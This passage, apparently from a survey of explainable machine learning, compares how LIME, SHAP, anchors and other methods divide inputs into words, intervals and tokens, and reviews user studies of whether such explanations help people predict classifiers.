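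Confident predictions also lower the score. When Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with a ranking better suited to anchors, the overlap on Yelp was 0.35 for all reviews but 0.80 for reviews with a predicted probability below 0.75. IMDB's low score may therefore be partly due to its lack of lukewarm reviews.

Researchers who favour rules have instead measured how often an explanation correctly predicts the classifier's output on the inputs it covers. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, uses this measure to compare them with LIME on the Adult data and on hospital readmissions. Anchors were more precise at every level of coverage. But LIME's coverage is unclear, so the test had to assign it a range based on distance from the explained input. This disadvantages LIME, just as ranking words by importance disadvantages anchors.

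Lopardo and Garreau's test is therefore useful for learning how to read an anchor, though it is a poor way to decide which method is better. Both methods highlight a few words, and Lopardo and Garreau point out that people might expect the two sets to match roughly. Someone who reads an anchor as a list of the most important words will usually be wrong on long reviews with confident predictions. If the software chose the anchor word more or less arbitrarily from many sufficient ones, even a reader who understands anchors learns little about the classifier from it.

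### Features against rules on film reviews

Cesarini and colleagues compared weighted words with rules on IMDB reviews, using automatic measures and a survey. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word. It classified 86.3% of the reviews correctly. They repeated the tests with vocabularies of the 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 most common words.

The test for weighted words was to remove sets of words and measure the correlation between the change in the classifier's output and the sum of the removed words' weights. The correlation was 0.92 for LIME with the full vocabulary and 0.78 for SHAP with 1,000 words. SHAP ran out of memory with 10,000 words. The rules from Anchors were correct 65% of the time with the full vocabulary. An average rule covered 7% of the reviews.

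Cesarini and colleagues concluded that explanations based on features are more faithful than rules. A correlation of 0.92 and an accuracy of 65% can't establish that, because they are on different scales. The researchers did use a single measure to compare models that imitate the classifier on all reviews. Logistic regression agreed with the classifier on 99% of predictions, and a decision tree with 20 rules agreed on 76%. But the classifier is itself a sum of weighted words, so a model of the same form was bound to imitate it well. If the classifier had been built from rules, the decision tree could have agreed with it more often than logistic regression did.

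The 65% is still a bad sign for Anchors. It appears to be the share of reviews covered by a rule that the rule classifies correctly, and guessing would get about half right. An anchor must be correct for 95% of the altered copies of one review, but this result suggests that the rule is correct for a much smaller share of real reviews with the same words.

In the survey, Cesarini and colleagues timed 42 participants, recruited online, as they labelled reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations. Each participant also rated, from 1 to 5, four explanations of one prediction, and chose the most trustworthy of four explanations of another. Two of the four came from LIME and Anchors. The other two, a logistic regression and a decision tree, described the classifier as a whole.

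| Explanation | Average satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (words, whole classifier) | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree (rules, whole classifier) | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors (rule, one prediction) | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME (words, one prediction) | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors seemed to speed people up the most, so Cesarini and colleagues call it the most useful of the four. But faster answers aren't evidence that people understood the classifier better, because they can label a film review without any help, and a single word such as "great" may let them answer without reading the rest.

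The ratings also don't measure whether the units matched the classifier's reasons. People explained their choices by saying that the words were "really related to the movie" or that the explanation "sounds like a review". They judged whether the words made sense to them, but could not check whether the classifier had used those words.

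## How far the explanation depends on how the data were divided

Suppose a classifier approves everyone aged 35 or over and rejects everyone younger, regardless of the other columns. By default, LIME's software divides age at the quartiles of the training data. If those quartiles are 30, 40 and 50, the explanation for a 37-year-old gives a weight to "age between 30 and 40", and the classifier's cutoff of 35 does not appear in it.

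The weight can also have the wrong sign. When all altered rows count equally, the weight is the average output in the person's age interval minus the average output across the other three intervals. The average output is 0 below 30, 0.5 from 30 to 40, and 1 in each of the two intervals above 40.

| Age | Prediction | Unit shown | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Reject | Under 30 | 0 − (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = −0.83 |
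| 33 | Reject | 30 to 40 | 0.5 − (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = −0.17 |
| 37 | Approve | 30 to 40 | 0.5 − (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = −0.17 |
| 45 | Approve | 40 to 50 | 1 − (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = +0.50 |

The classifier approved the 37-year-old because of her age, yet the explanation gives her age a negative weight. If ages were divided only at 35, the weight for her age would be +1 and the weight for the 33-year-old's age would be −1.

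The quartiles depend only on the training data, so they need not match the ages at which the classifier's output changes. Garreau and von Luxburg noted in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), that using intervals also removes the obvious link between LIME's weights and the classifier's gradient, and makes it much harder to see how the classifier's local behaviour affects the weights.

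### Why the boundary disappears

Sokol and Flach trace the problem to the step after LIME divides a feature into intervals, when it merges all the intervals except the explained person's into a single value, 0. For the 37-year-old, this groups people under 30, whom the classifier rejects, with people over 40, whom it approves. The explanation can therefore miss the classifier's boundary even when the intervals follow it closely.

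To measure the loss, Sokol and Flach use Gini impurity, which for one region is

G = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of the region's rows that belong to class c. They average G over the regions in proportion to their numbers of rows. The result is 0 if every region contains only one class.

In the age example, the impurity is 0.47 with no cuts and 0.125 with the four quartile intervals. It rises to 0.46 after the software merges the three intervals that don't contain the 37-year-old, which reverses nearly all of the reduction from the quartiles. A single cut at 35 would reduce the impurity to 0.

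### Why the weights depend on the sample

The merged group's average output depends on how many of its rows come from each side of the boundary. LIME samples the intervals equally often, so two thirds of the rows outside the 37-year-old's interval are approvals. If 80% of those rows came from people under 30 instead, the group's average output would be 0.2, and her weight would change from negative to positive (0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3) even with the same classifier, person and cuts.

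Sokol and Flach derived the general result for ordinary least squares, which they describe as a bare-bones version of LIME. For two columns and no intercept, the weights θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy

θ₁ + θ₂ × a/(a + b) = m₁

θ₁ × a/(a + c) + θ₂ = m₂.

Here *a* is the number of sampled rows that match the explained row on both columns, *b* the number that match only on the first, and *c* the number that match only on the second. The average output is m₁ for rows that match on the first column and m₂ for rows that match on the second.

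Suppose 4 rows fall in the same bins as the explained row on both columns, 4 match it on only the first column and 8 on only the second. Suppose also that the classifier's average output is 0.75 over all the rows that match on the first column and 0.5 over all those that match on the second. A linear model fitted by least squares without an intercept then gives the columns weights of 0.6 and 0.3. Different cuts that gave counts of 5, 5 and 10 and the same averages would produce the same weights, even if they followed the classifier's boundary much better or worse. If the model has an intercept, as LIME's does, the rows that match on neither column also affect the weights.

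The explanation is easy to manipulate because it depends on both the sample and the cuts between intervals. Sokol and Flach point out that someone could get different or even opposite explanations by changing either one while keeping the other fixed. They also conclude that using more than three intervals per column may bring no benefit, because the two cuts around the explained value matter most.

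### Cutting where the classifier changes

Sokol and Flach propose choosing the cuts with a decision tree fitted to the classifier's predictions near the explained row. For the age classifier, the tree would cut at 35. A tree can also cut one column differently depending on the value of another, and it keeps its regions separate instead of merging them into ones and zeros.

A comparison of trees with quartiles used four datasets, two for classification (wine and breast cancer) and two for predicting a number (Boston house prices and diabetes). Trees generally needed far fewer regions to separate the outcomes equally well. On the house price data, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile intervals that produced 441. On the diabetes data, the tree had 224 regions and the quartile intervals produced 428.

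The comparison favours trees, because fitting a tree minimises the same impurity that the test measures, and Sokol and Flach tested each tree on the rows they had fitted it to. They also used the datasets' own outcomes instead of a classifier's predictions. A tree with 80 regions is also too large to read as an explanation. But the case for looking at the classifier before dividing the data doesn't depend on this experiment, and Delaunay's results for anchors also support it.

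### Grouped ages and merged races

Data can also be divided before any explanation method runs, when someone prepares the columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagine a lender that wrongly rejects Ann, who is 30. Her age gets a high SHAP value because 30 is unusually low in the lender's data. The lender then groups ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and explains the same decision again. Ann's age now looks typical, so its SHAP value falls.

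Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect for a real person in ACS Income, a dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia. Age was originally the most important column in this person's explanation. When they divided ages into 12 intervals of equal width and replaced each age with its interval's median, age fell to fifth place, even though the classifier stayed the same.

A larger experiment on the same data used a new classifier for each way of dividing age. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings, and where it had been the most important column, it often fell by three to five places. Some of this movement may reflect real differences in what the classifiers used. A shift of 20 places is possible in a dataset with eight columns only because the ranking lists each category's yes/no column separately.

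Merging categories had a similar effect. On ACS Public Coverage, where the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that merging diluted it. However, they measured the importance of race by adding up the SHAP values of its yes/no columns. Amoukou and colleagues showed that such sums are generally wrong, and merging also changes the number of columns being added.

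Hwang and colleagues then asked whether a company could use such choices to hide discrimination from an auditor. In their scenario, the company prepares the data and gives them to the auditor, who can run the classifier and computes SHAP values. A search algorithm searched for age intervals that would push age as far down the feature ranking as possible. The explanations still had to match the original predictions at least as often as they did with equal-width intervals. An explanation matches if its SHAP values add up to the predicted class.

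In most cases, the search lowered age's rank more than equal-width intervals did. On ACS Income, the explanations matched 88.6% of predictions with two intervals and 94.6% with seven. On ACS Public Coverage, they matched 94.4% and 97.4%. When races were merged, they matched at least 98% on both datasets. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations matched the predictions would therefore find little wrong with most of them, though the mismatch for one person in nine with two intervals on ACS Income should raise questions.

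The paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier stayed fixed in this experiment. It is fixed in the description of the setup, but in the formal account it always learns from the transformed column. If it stayed fixed, the low SHAP values hid how much it used age or race. A classifier trained on merged race categories can't use the race column to distinguish White from Black applicants, so a low value for race could be correct, although the classifier could still discriminate through other columns.

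### A frozen classifier and six ways of cutting age

Patel tested the effect of dividing age into intervals while keeping the classifier fixed. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on the Adult data and froze it. The software replaced each age with the midpoint of its interval before passing it to the forest. The six conditions used three, five or ten intervals, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. After the experiment, Patel confirmed that no tree had changed.

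Dividing age into three intervals changes the data a lot. With intervals of equal width, every age under 41.3 was replaced by 29.2. With intervals containing equal numbers of people, every age from 44 to 90 was replaced by 67. Each method changed ages by an average of 6.4 years.

Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, with three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME. Patel turned off LIME's own division of values into intervals, which would have divided age even in the comparison condition.

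Both methods use random samples, so their results vary a little between identical runs. Patel measured this variation by comparing repeated runs on the original ages, and used it as a noise floor. The table shows the median change in age's attribution as a multiple of that floor. A change in SHAP counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the differences between repeated runs.

| Intervals | SHAP change / noise | LIME change / noise | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
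|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's value for age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's did in two. Dividing each attribution by the total for all columns reduces LIME's count to one. A ratio below 1 means that a user who compared two single runs couldn't distinguish the effect of the intervals from ordinary variation, though the intervals may still have affected LIME.

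The predicted class changed for one to seven of the 120 people. The forest's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks high earners above others, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Someone who checked only the predictions would conclude that how age was divided hardly mattered.

KernelSHAP's noise was tiny, so a change that is large relative to it can still be small. With three equal-width intervals, the median change in age's SHAP value was 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability, which could matter to someone who wants to know how much her age counted. With ten equal-frequency intervals, the median change was 0.0009, which would round to zero at two decimal places.

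Dividing age into intervals barely changed how the explanations ranked the columns. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after the division was at least 0.979 in every condition, where 1 means an identical order, and the three most important columns typically stayed the same. With three equal-width intervals, though, age itself moved by at least one place in SHAP's rankings for 80% of people. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data changed its ranking more than dividing age did.

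The median of LIME's measure of how well its linear model fits stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including the two where age's weight changed by more than the noise, so the measure did not reveal those changes. Switching on LIME's own intervals raised the median to about 0.62, so a better score can come from explaining intervals instead of the original ages.

### The input changed too

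These results don't show that KernelSHAP gave wrong explanations, because the forest received different ages. KernelSHAP's altered rows mix the explained person's columns with a background person's, and rounding the age before or after the mixing gives the same row. Patel therefore proved that

KernelSHAP(f ∘ q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B)),

where f is the forest, q rounds the age, x is the explained person and B is the background. The left side explains a forest that receives rounded ages. The right side explains the original forest's prediction for a person with a rounded age, compared with background people whose ages are rounded too. A numerical check on 12 people found no difference between the two.

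With the original ages, the classifier that switches at 35 approves 62.5% of people. A 37-year-old has a SHAP value of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 for age, and a 33-year-old has 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. If the software replaces every age from 30 to 40 with 35, the classifier approves 75% of people, and both applicants get 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The 33-year-old's value rose because her prediction changed. The 37-year-old's prediction stayed the same, but her value fell because the approval rate she is compared with rose. Both new values are correct for the rounded ages.

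This kind of experiment can't separate the effect of the representation from that of the new input. It also doesn't show that LIME is more robust than SHAP. When the gap between the prediction and the background average changes, the SHAP values must change too, while LIME can account for the shift in its intercept. LIME also fits a straight line over the original ages to outputs that now rise in steps, which may smooth the steps away, and its greater noise may hide a real effect. Patel couldn't determine which of these explained the difference. The study covers only one column, one dataset and one type of classifier.

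### When software cuts up words

A classifier may not receive whole words, even though they seem to be the natural units of text. According to *More Than Words* (2021), token-level explanations usually use the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which one tokenizer splits into "sp" and "ending".

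Splitting a word changes the set of players in the Shapley game, which can also change the values of the other words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "good" into "go" and "od", and the three-word classifier needs both pieces to recognise the word. For "The food was not bad, in fact good", the prediction is now positive if the text has both "not" and "bad", or both "go" and "od". All four tokens have the same role, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4. "Good" had a value of 2/3 as a single word, but its pieces add up to 1/2. "Not" and "bad" each rise from 1/6 to 1/4, although the classifier treats every ordinary review as it did before.

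As with the yes/no columns of a category, adding up the scores of the pieces doesn't generally give the Shapley value of the whole. Adding them is still a reasonable way to make scores readable. *DePass* (2025), which presents a different attribution method, supports this for names such as "Catalonia", which its tokenizer splits into "Catal" and "onia".

More tokens also mean more subsets to sample. If three words in an eight-word review each split in two, the number of subsets rises from 256 to 2,048. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of model runs, very fine splitting may make faithful token scores harder to recover, but it doesn't test this for text.

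*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) provides the most direct experimental evidence. Multilingual models share one vocabulary among about 100 languages and tend to split more words than monolingual models do. The multilingual model XLM-R splits 26.1% of English words, while the English model RoBERTa splits 7.6%. Across six pairs of models, the more the multilingual model's splitting exceeded the monolingual model's, the less faithful its explanations were relative to the monolingual model's, with a correlation of −0.91 for the comprehensiveness measure. But the study compared only six pairs, and the models also differed in other ways, including size.

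Zhao and Aletras therefore gave the French RoBERTa's tokenizer to two other models and adapted them to French. The table shows the results for attention-based explanations. Scores are relative to random explanations, which score 1, and higher is better for both measures.

| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.287 | 1.573 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.241 | 1.305 |
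| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.230 | 1.394 |
| XLM-R, original | Multilingual | 1.081 | 1.087 |

The adapted XLM-R scored closer to the French model than to the original XLM-R, even though it started with all of XLM-R's weights except the token embeddings. This suggests that the tokenizer matters a lot. But the test measures faithfulness, not how far the attributions moved, and changing the tokenizer also changes the model's input and what the model learns from it.

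Part of the gap may come from the test, which keeps or removes a fixed share of the tokens and counts a word split into three pieces as three tokens. Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" (unpleasant) whole, while multilingual BERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". Removing only one piece leaves a partial word that the model may handle badly. With the soft tests, which weaken every token according to its score, Zhao and Aletras found no significant difference between multilingual and single-language models.

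Scoring pieces of words can also reveal patterns that a single score for each word can't show. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) examined words with negative affixes, such as the "un" in "unhappy". When a language model judged the sentiment of single words, the affixes that made a word negative received high scores. This pattern didn't appear when the model judged whether a word was a negation. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows similar highlights on negation suffixes, though only in selected examples.

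### What a reader can still rely on

A short list of the most important columns seems safer to rely on than the size of any one attribution. Patel's results support this, but Hwang and colleagues found large shifts in rank for some people. The results may differ because Patel kept each categorical variable as one column and reported medians, while Hwang and colleagues ranked many separate yes/no columns and emphasized the largest shifts.

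The edges of an interval are not evidence of where the classifier changes its output. A user can find those points by running the classifier on every age from 30 to 40 while keeping the other columns fixed. A counterfactual search over the original ages would also find that 35 is the nearest age that changes the result for the rejected 33-year-old, whatever intervals another method used. For such checks, an auditor needs the original columns and a record of every transformation applied to them before they reach the classifier.

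In text, a highlighted token may show only roughly where the important words are. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that for three gradient-based methods, about 10% of the four highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. It suggests that some methods may identify a signal's approximate location rather than the exact token. A reader can test a highlight by removing the whole word, then its neighbours, and rerunning the classifier after each removal. Comparing token scores between two models is much less informative if their tokenizers split the text differently.

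## Which units help people predict what the classifier will do

In a forward simulation test, people predict a classifier's output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they know the output for one input and predict the output for an edited copy of it. Both tests can easily make an explanation look more useful than it is.

### How simulation tests can mislead

An explanation can reveal the label people are asked to predict. For example, the three-word classifier's Shapley values for "The food was not bad, in fact good" are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Someone who sees these values while predicting the label of that review can get it just by adding them up, which teaches them nothing about other reviews. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs the explanations covered.

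People can also predict the classifier's output well by guessing the true label. Most readers would call "The food was not bad, in fact good" positive without knowing anything about the classifier. "The food was bad, not good" is a better test item because the classifier gets it wrong. Hase and Bansal's text classifier was about 81% accurate, so a person who ignored it and judged every review correctly would score about 81% on an ordinary sample, but only 50% if half the test items were classifier errors.

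A test also needs a baseline, since people can learn a lot from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly on text and 70.7% on tables before they saw any explanation. Researchers who measured only the final score could attribute all of that accuracy to the explanations.

If people can skip questions, an anchor that applies to 5% of inputs could get a perfect score from the few questions they choose to answer. Hase and Bansal therefore required an answer to every question, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues let people skip questions in their test of anchors.

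### Early tests with highlighted text

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed online workers whole texts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the output of a small neural network. For comparison, some workers saw randomly chosen words highlighted. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, including many that the network had misclassified.

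| How the words were chosen | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The effect was largest when the network was wrong. When it had labelled a positive film review negative, people guessed its label correctly 35.5% of the time with ten random words highlighted, compared with 78.1% with the words chosen by deletion. Without useful highlights, people evidently relied on their own reading of the review.

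The workers made these gains when predicting the label of the same text whose explanation they were looking at. The highlighted words were the ones that supported the network's prediction, so "hilarious" and "funniest" revealed the label. The test shows that people could infer the label from those words, but not that they could predict the label of another review.

Workers struggled to predict the network's output when it had learned something odd. It associated "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews because of the films in its training data, and most workers guessed wrong when an explanation included those names. Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with a deletion test, which measured how far the network's confidence fell when the explanation's top words were removed. For film reviews, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on the type of correct or incorrect prediction,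 so a deletion test is a weak guide to whether an explanation will help a person.

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared single words with phrases of two to four words. In the task closest to a simulation test, people saw only the three highest-scoring fragments of a text and guessed the class that a small neural network had confidently predicted. Correct guesses scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, wrong guesses scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if unsure, and stating no preference scored 0.

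The table gives average scores for Amazon reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. LRP and DeepLIFT score words by passing the network's output back through its layers, and a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores.

| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, phrases | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
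| DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.69 | – | 0.70 | – |

Phrases did better than words for both LRP and DeepLIFT. But random phrases also did better than random words, and on the abstracts, switching from words to phrases raised the score more for random selections (0.22) than for either method (0.18 and 0.12). Three phrases contain six to twelve words instead of three, so much of the benefit may come from showing more text. LIME's single words scored far higher than the phrases in the table, so on this task the choice of method mattered more than the size of the unit.

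The other two tasks were harder. In the first, people saw explanations from a good classifier and a worse one and had to say which was better. On the Amazon reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. In the second, people guessed the true class of texts on which the classifier was unsure, and most methods scored close to zero.

### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid all of these problems. They compared LIME, anchors, prototypes, the decision-boundary method (a counterfactual with a path leading to it) and a composite of all four. They tested these on film review excerpts and the Adult income data.

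The forward test had four phases:

1. People studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its true label, the classifier's prediction and an edited copy of the input. They predicted the classifier's output for the copy, then predicted it again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits changed the output. In both tests, correct and incorrect predictions of each class were equally common among the original inputs.

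The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished extremely quickly. Ten people took a second test with a different dataset and method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine text and tabular data.

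| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototypes | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

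Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant. LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output on tabular data by 11.25 points (interval 2.4 to 20.1), and prototypes raised their accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1). No method clearly helped on text.

Both positive results are uncertain. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be statistically significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. There were only about four tests for each combination of method and dataset. LIME's interval on tables also overlaps those of anchors and the decision-boundary method, so the study doesn't show that weights are better than rules or counterfactuals. The prototypes were used to explain a separate network, which makes them harder to compare with the rest.

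The null results are just as uncertain. The interval for prototypes on text runs from −6.0 to 13.4 points, so it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. The forward test also depended on memory, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

Tables may have been easier partly because people could remember what they learned from earlier rows. Every row of the Adult data has the same columns, so a person who learns that more education raises the prediction can apply this to the next row. Two short film reviews may share no important words, in which case seeing explanations for sixteen reviews helps a reader very little with the seventeenth, whichever unit the explanations use.

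Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating on both text (4.78) and tables (5.36), and prototypes received the lowest on tables (4.20). But the ratings didn't predict whether people answered correctly, so they are a poor substitute for testing people. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and the range for tables was almost the same.

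### How each unit failed on one review

One of the counterfactual test items began with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier labelled positive. It labelled the edited copy, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 people predicted the change, and no explanation method improved on the guesses people had made beforehand.

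- The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and gave no information about the new label.
- LIME listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04, and an intercept of 0.91. With all five words gone, its linear model would still give a value of 0.91, so a reader would expect the label to stay positive. The list included all three words that the edit changed.
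- The decision-boundary method showed that replacements such as "sappy" for "bittersweet" and "link" for "form" would make the review negative. Readers couldn't tell whether "teary" and "devoid" resembled "sappy" and "link" in the way that mattered.
- The prototype came with no important words marked, so nobody could see what the edit would do to the resemblance.

Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate what is sufficient for a prediction from what is necessary. The anchor gave a sufficient condition, but people were asked to predict what the classifier would do without it.

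The explanations were more useful for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The edit replaced "Pretty much sucks" with "Mostly just bothers" and "has" with "looks", and the label stayed positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the prototype method marked "but" and "funny". The edit happened to leave all of these words unchanged. With these two methods, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

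### What the text results cover

The text classifiers in all three studies were small by current standards. Hase and Bansal used a recurrent network that processed one sentence at a time, and their tabular classifier was smaller still, with two hidden layers of 50 units. Nguyen used a text network with a single hidden layer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a network that detected short runs of words.

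These studies don't show whether people would be better or worse at predicting classifiers built on large language models. Sun and colleagues used larger models, and pairs of phrases usually helped most in their simulation test, but another language model made the predictions. This result is a good reason to test phrase pairs on people, but it can't replace that test, because a language model doesn't have to remember sixteen examples or work out what a highlight means in the way a person does.

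### Reading an explanation correctly

Delaunay compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals in an online study with 280 people. The classifiers predicted either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's weight category. Participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with or without an explanation, and then picked the columns they thought the classifier had used. The score measured how closely their choices matched the columns in the explanation.

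Rules did best. On the obesity data, a median of 90% of the columns people picked were in the rule. For attributions, the median was above 50% on both datasets. For counterfactuals, it was about 30%, no better than for people who saw no explanation.

Part of this gap may come from the length of the explanations. In one example from the obesity data, which has 15 columns, the attribution listed five columns, the rule three and the counterfactual two, so random picks would be right 33%, 20% and 13% of the time, respectively. The shorter length puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage, but length can't explain why rules did better than attributions.

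A bigger limitation is that the test measures whether people can read an explanation, not whether they can predict the classifier. For the three-word classifier and "The food was not bad, in fact good", the anchor is {good}. A participant who picked only "good" would get a perfect score, while one who also picked "not" and "bad" would lose marks even though the classifier uses those words too. Counterfactuals are at a further disadvantage because they list what would have to change rather than what the classifier used.

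On the obesity data, people found more of the relevant columns when attributions and rules appeared as text, but counterfactuals worked better as bar charts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, how well people thought they understood the classifier did not correlate with their scores.

### How people reason from weights

A test score doesn't show how people reached their answers. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the output of classifiers for tables with five columns. Some explanations were signed attributions, with bars for and against a class. Others were importance scores, which kept only the supporting bars and didn't show which class they supported.

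With signed attributions, everyone did the same thing: they added up the bars, usually by looking at the longest ones. Importance scores led to three different strategies:

- Some people looked for an earlier case with similar values in the columns that were important for the current one.
- Others worked out from earlier cases which class each column favoured, then added up the bars.
- A few ignored the values and learned patterns in the bars alone, such as "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", it is type 1. This is a mistake, because a column's importance depends on its value.

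Some people gave up on the explanations and went back to picking a few columns that seemed to matter and ignoring the others, as people did without explanations.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 others who failed a comprehension check. Each session had 10 training cases, followed by 18 test cases with the explanation shown and 18 without it. A separate group never saw explanations. The datasets were Adult, wine quality and forest type.

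When explanations were visible, people who saw signed attributions predicted the classifier's output significantly better than the group without explanations, and slightly better than people who saw importance scores. This is weak evidence of understanding, because they could get the answer by adding up the bars. The test with explanations hidden is more informative. People who had trained with either kind of explanation still generally did better than those who had never seen one, though the pattern varied between datasets. This result, from a much larger group of participants, fits Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME helped with tabular data.

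To find out which strategies the online participants used, the researchers wrote a small model of human memory for each one and checked which best fitted a person's answers. In the basic model, a person recalls earlier cases and gives each a weight of

S = exp(−αd − 0.5 ln Δt),

where d is how much the case differs from the current one, α is how sensitive the person is to such differences, and Δt is the time since they saw it. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The probability of answering with a class is that class's share of the total weight. The strategies differ in which columns or scores go into the comparison, and the adding strategy uses a weighted vote of the columns instead.

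When participants could see signed attributions, the adding strategy fitted everyone except the 14% whose answers looked random. Once the attributions were removed, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the dataset, kept adding up the effects they remembered. The rest went back to watching a few columns, which was less accurate. Many people had therefore learned to read the attribution bars without learning what the classifier did.

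These strategies were inferred from sets of 18 answers. The memory models generally fitted people's answers better than three standard machine learning models did. For signed attributions, however, a small neural network scored better on one of the two measures of fit, the one that penalises extra parameters. Adding up the bars is also easy with five columns. With the fifteen columns of Delaunay's obesity data, or the words of a long review, people might look only at the longest bar.

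### What people read into an explanation

People may also predict badly because they think an explanation includes information it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and classifiers that predicted disease risk from seven measurements. The classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to guarantee correct explanations.

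Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each column was to the classifier overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two columns, a counterfactual, and the classifier itself as an equation or a tree. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, the bar chart showed how important BMI was, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

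| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of two columns | 85% |
| Importance bar chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The classifier itself | 50% |

On statements that the explanations didn't settle, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% gave the right answer. They scored significantly lower with the other three. People understood the map and the bar chart best, but also over-interpreted them most often. With the bar chart and the classifier itself, people who drew an unfounded conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

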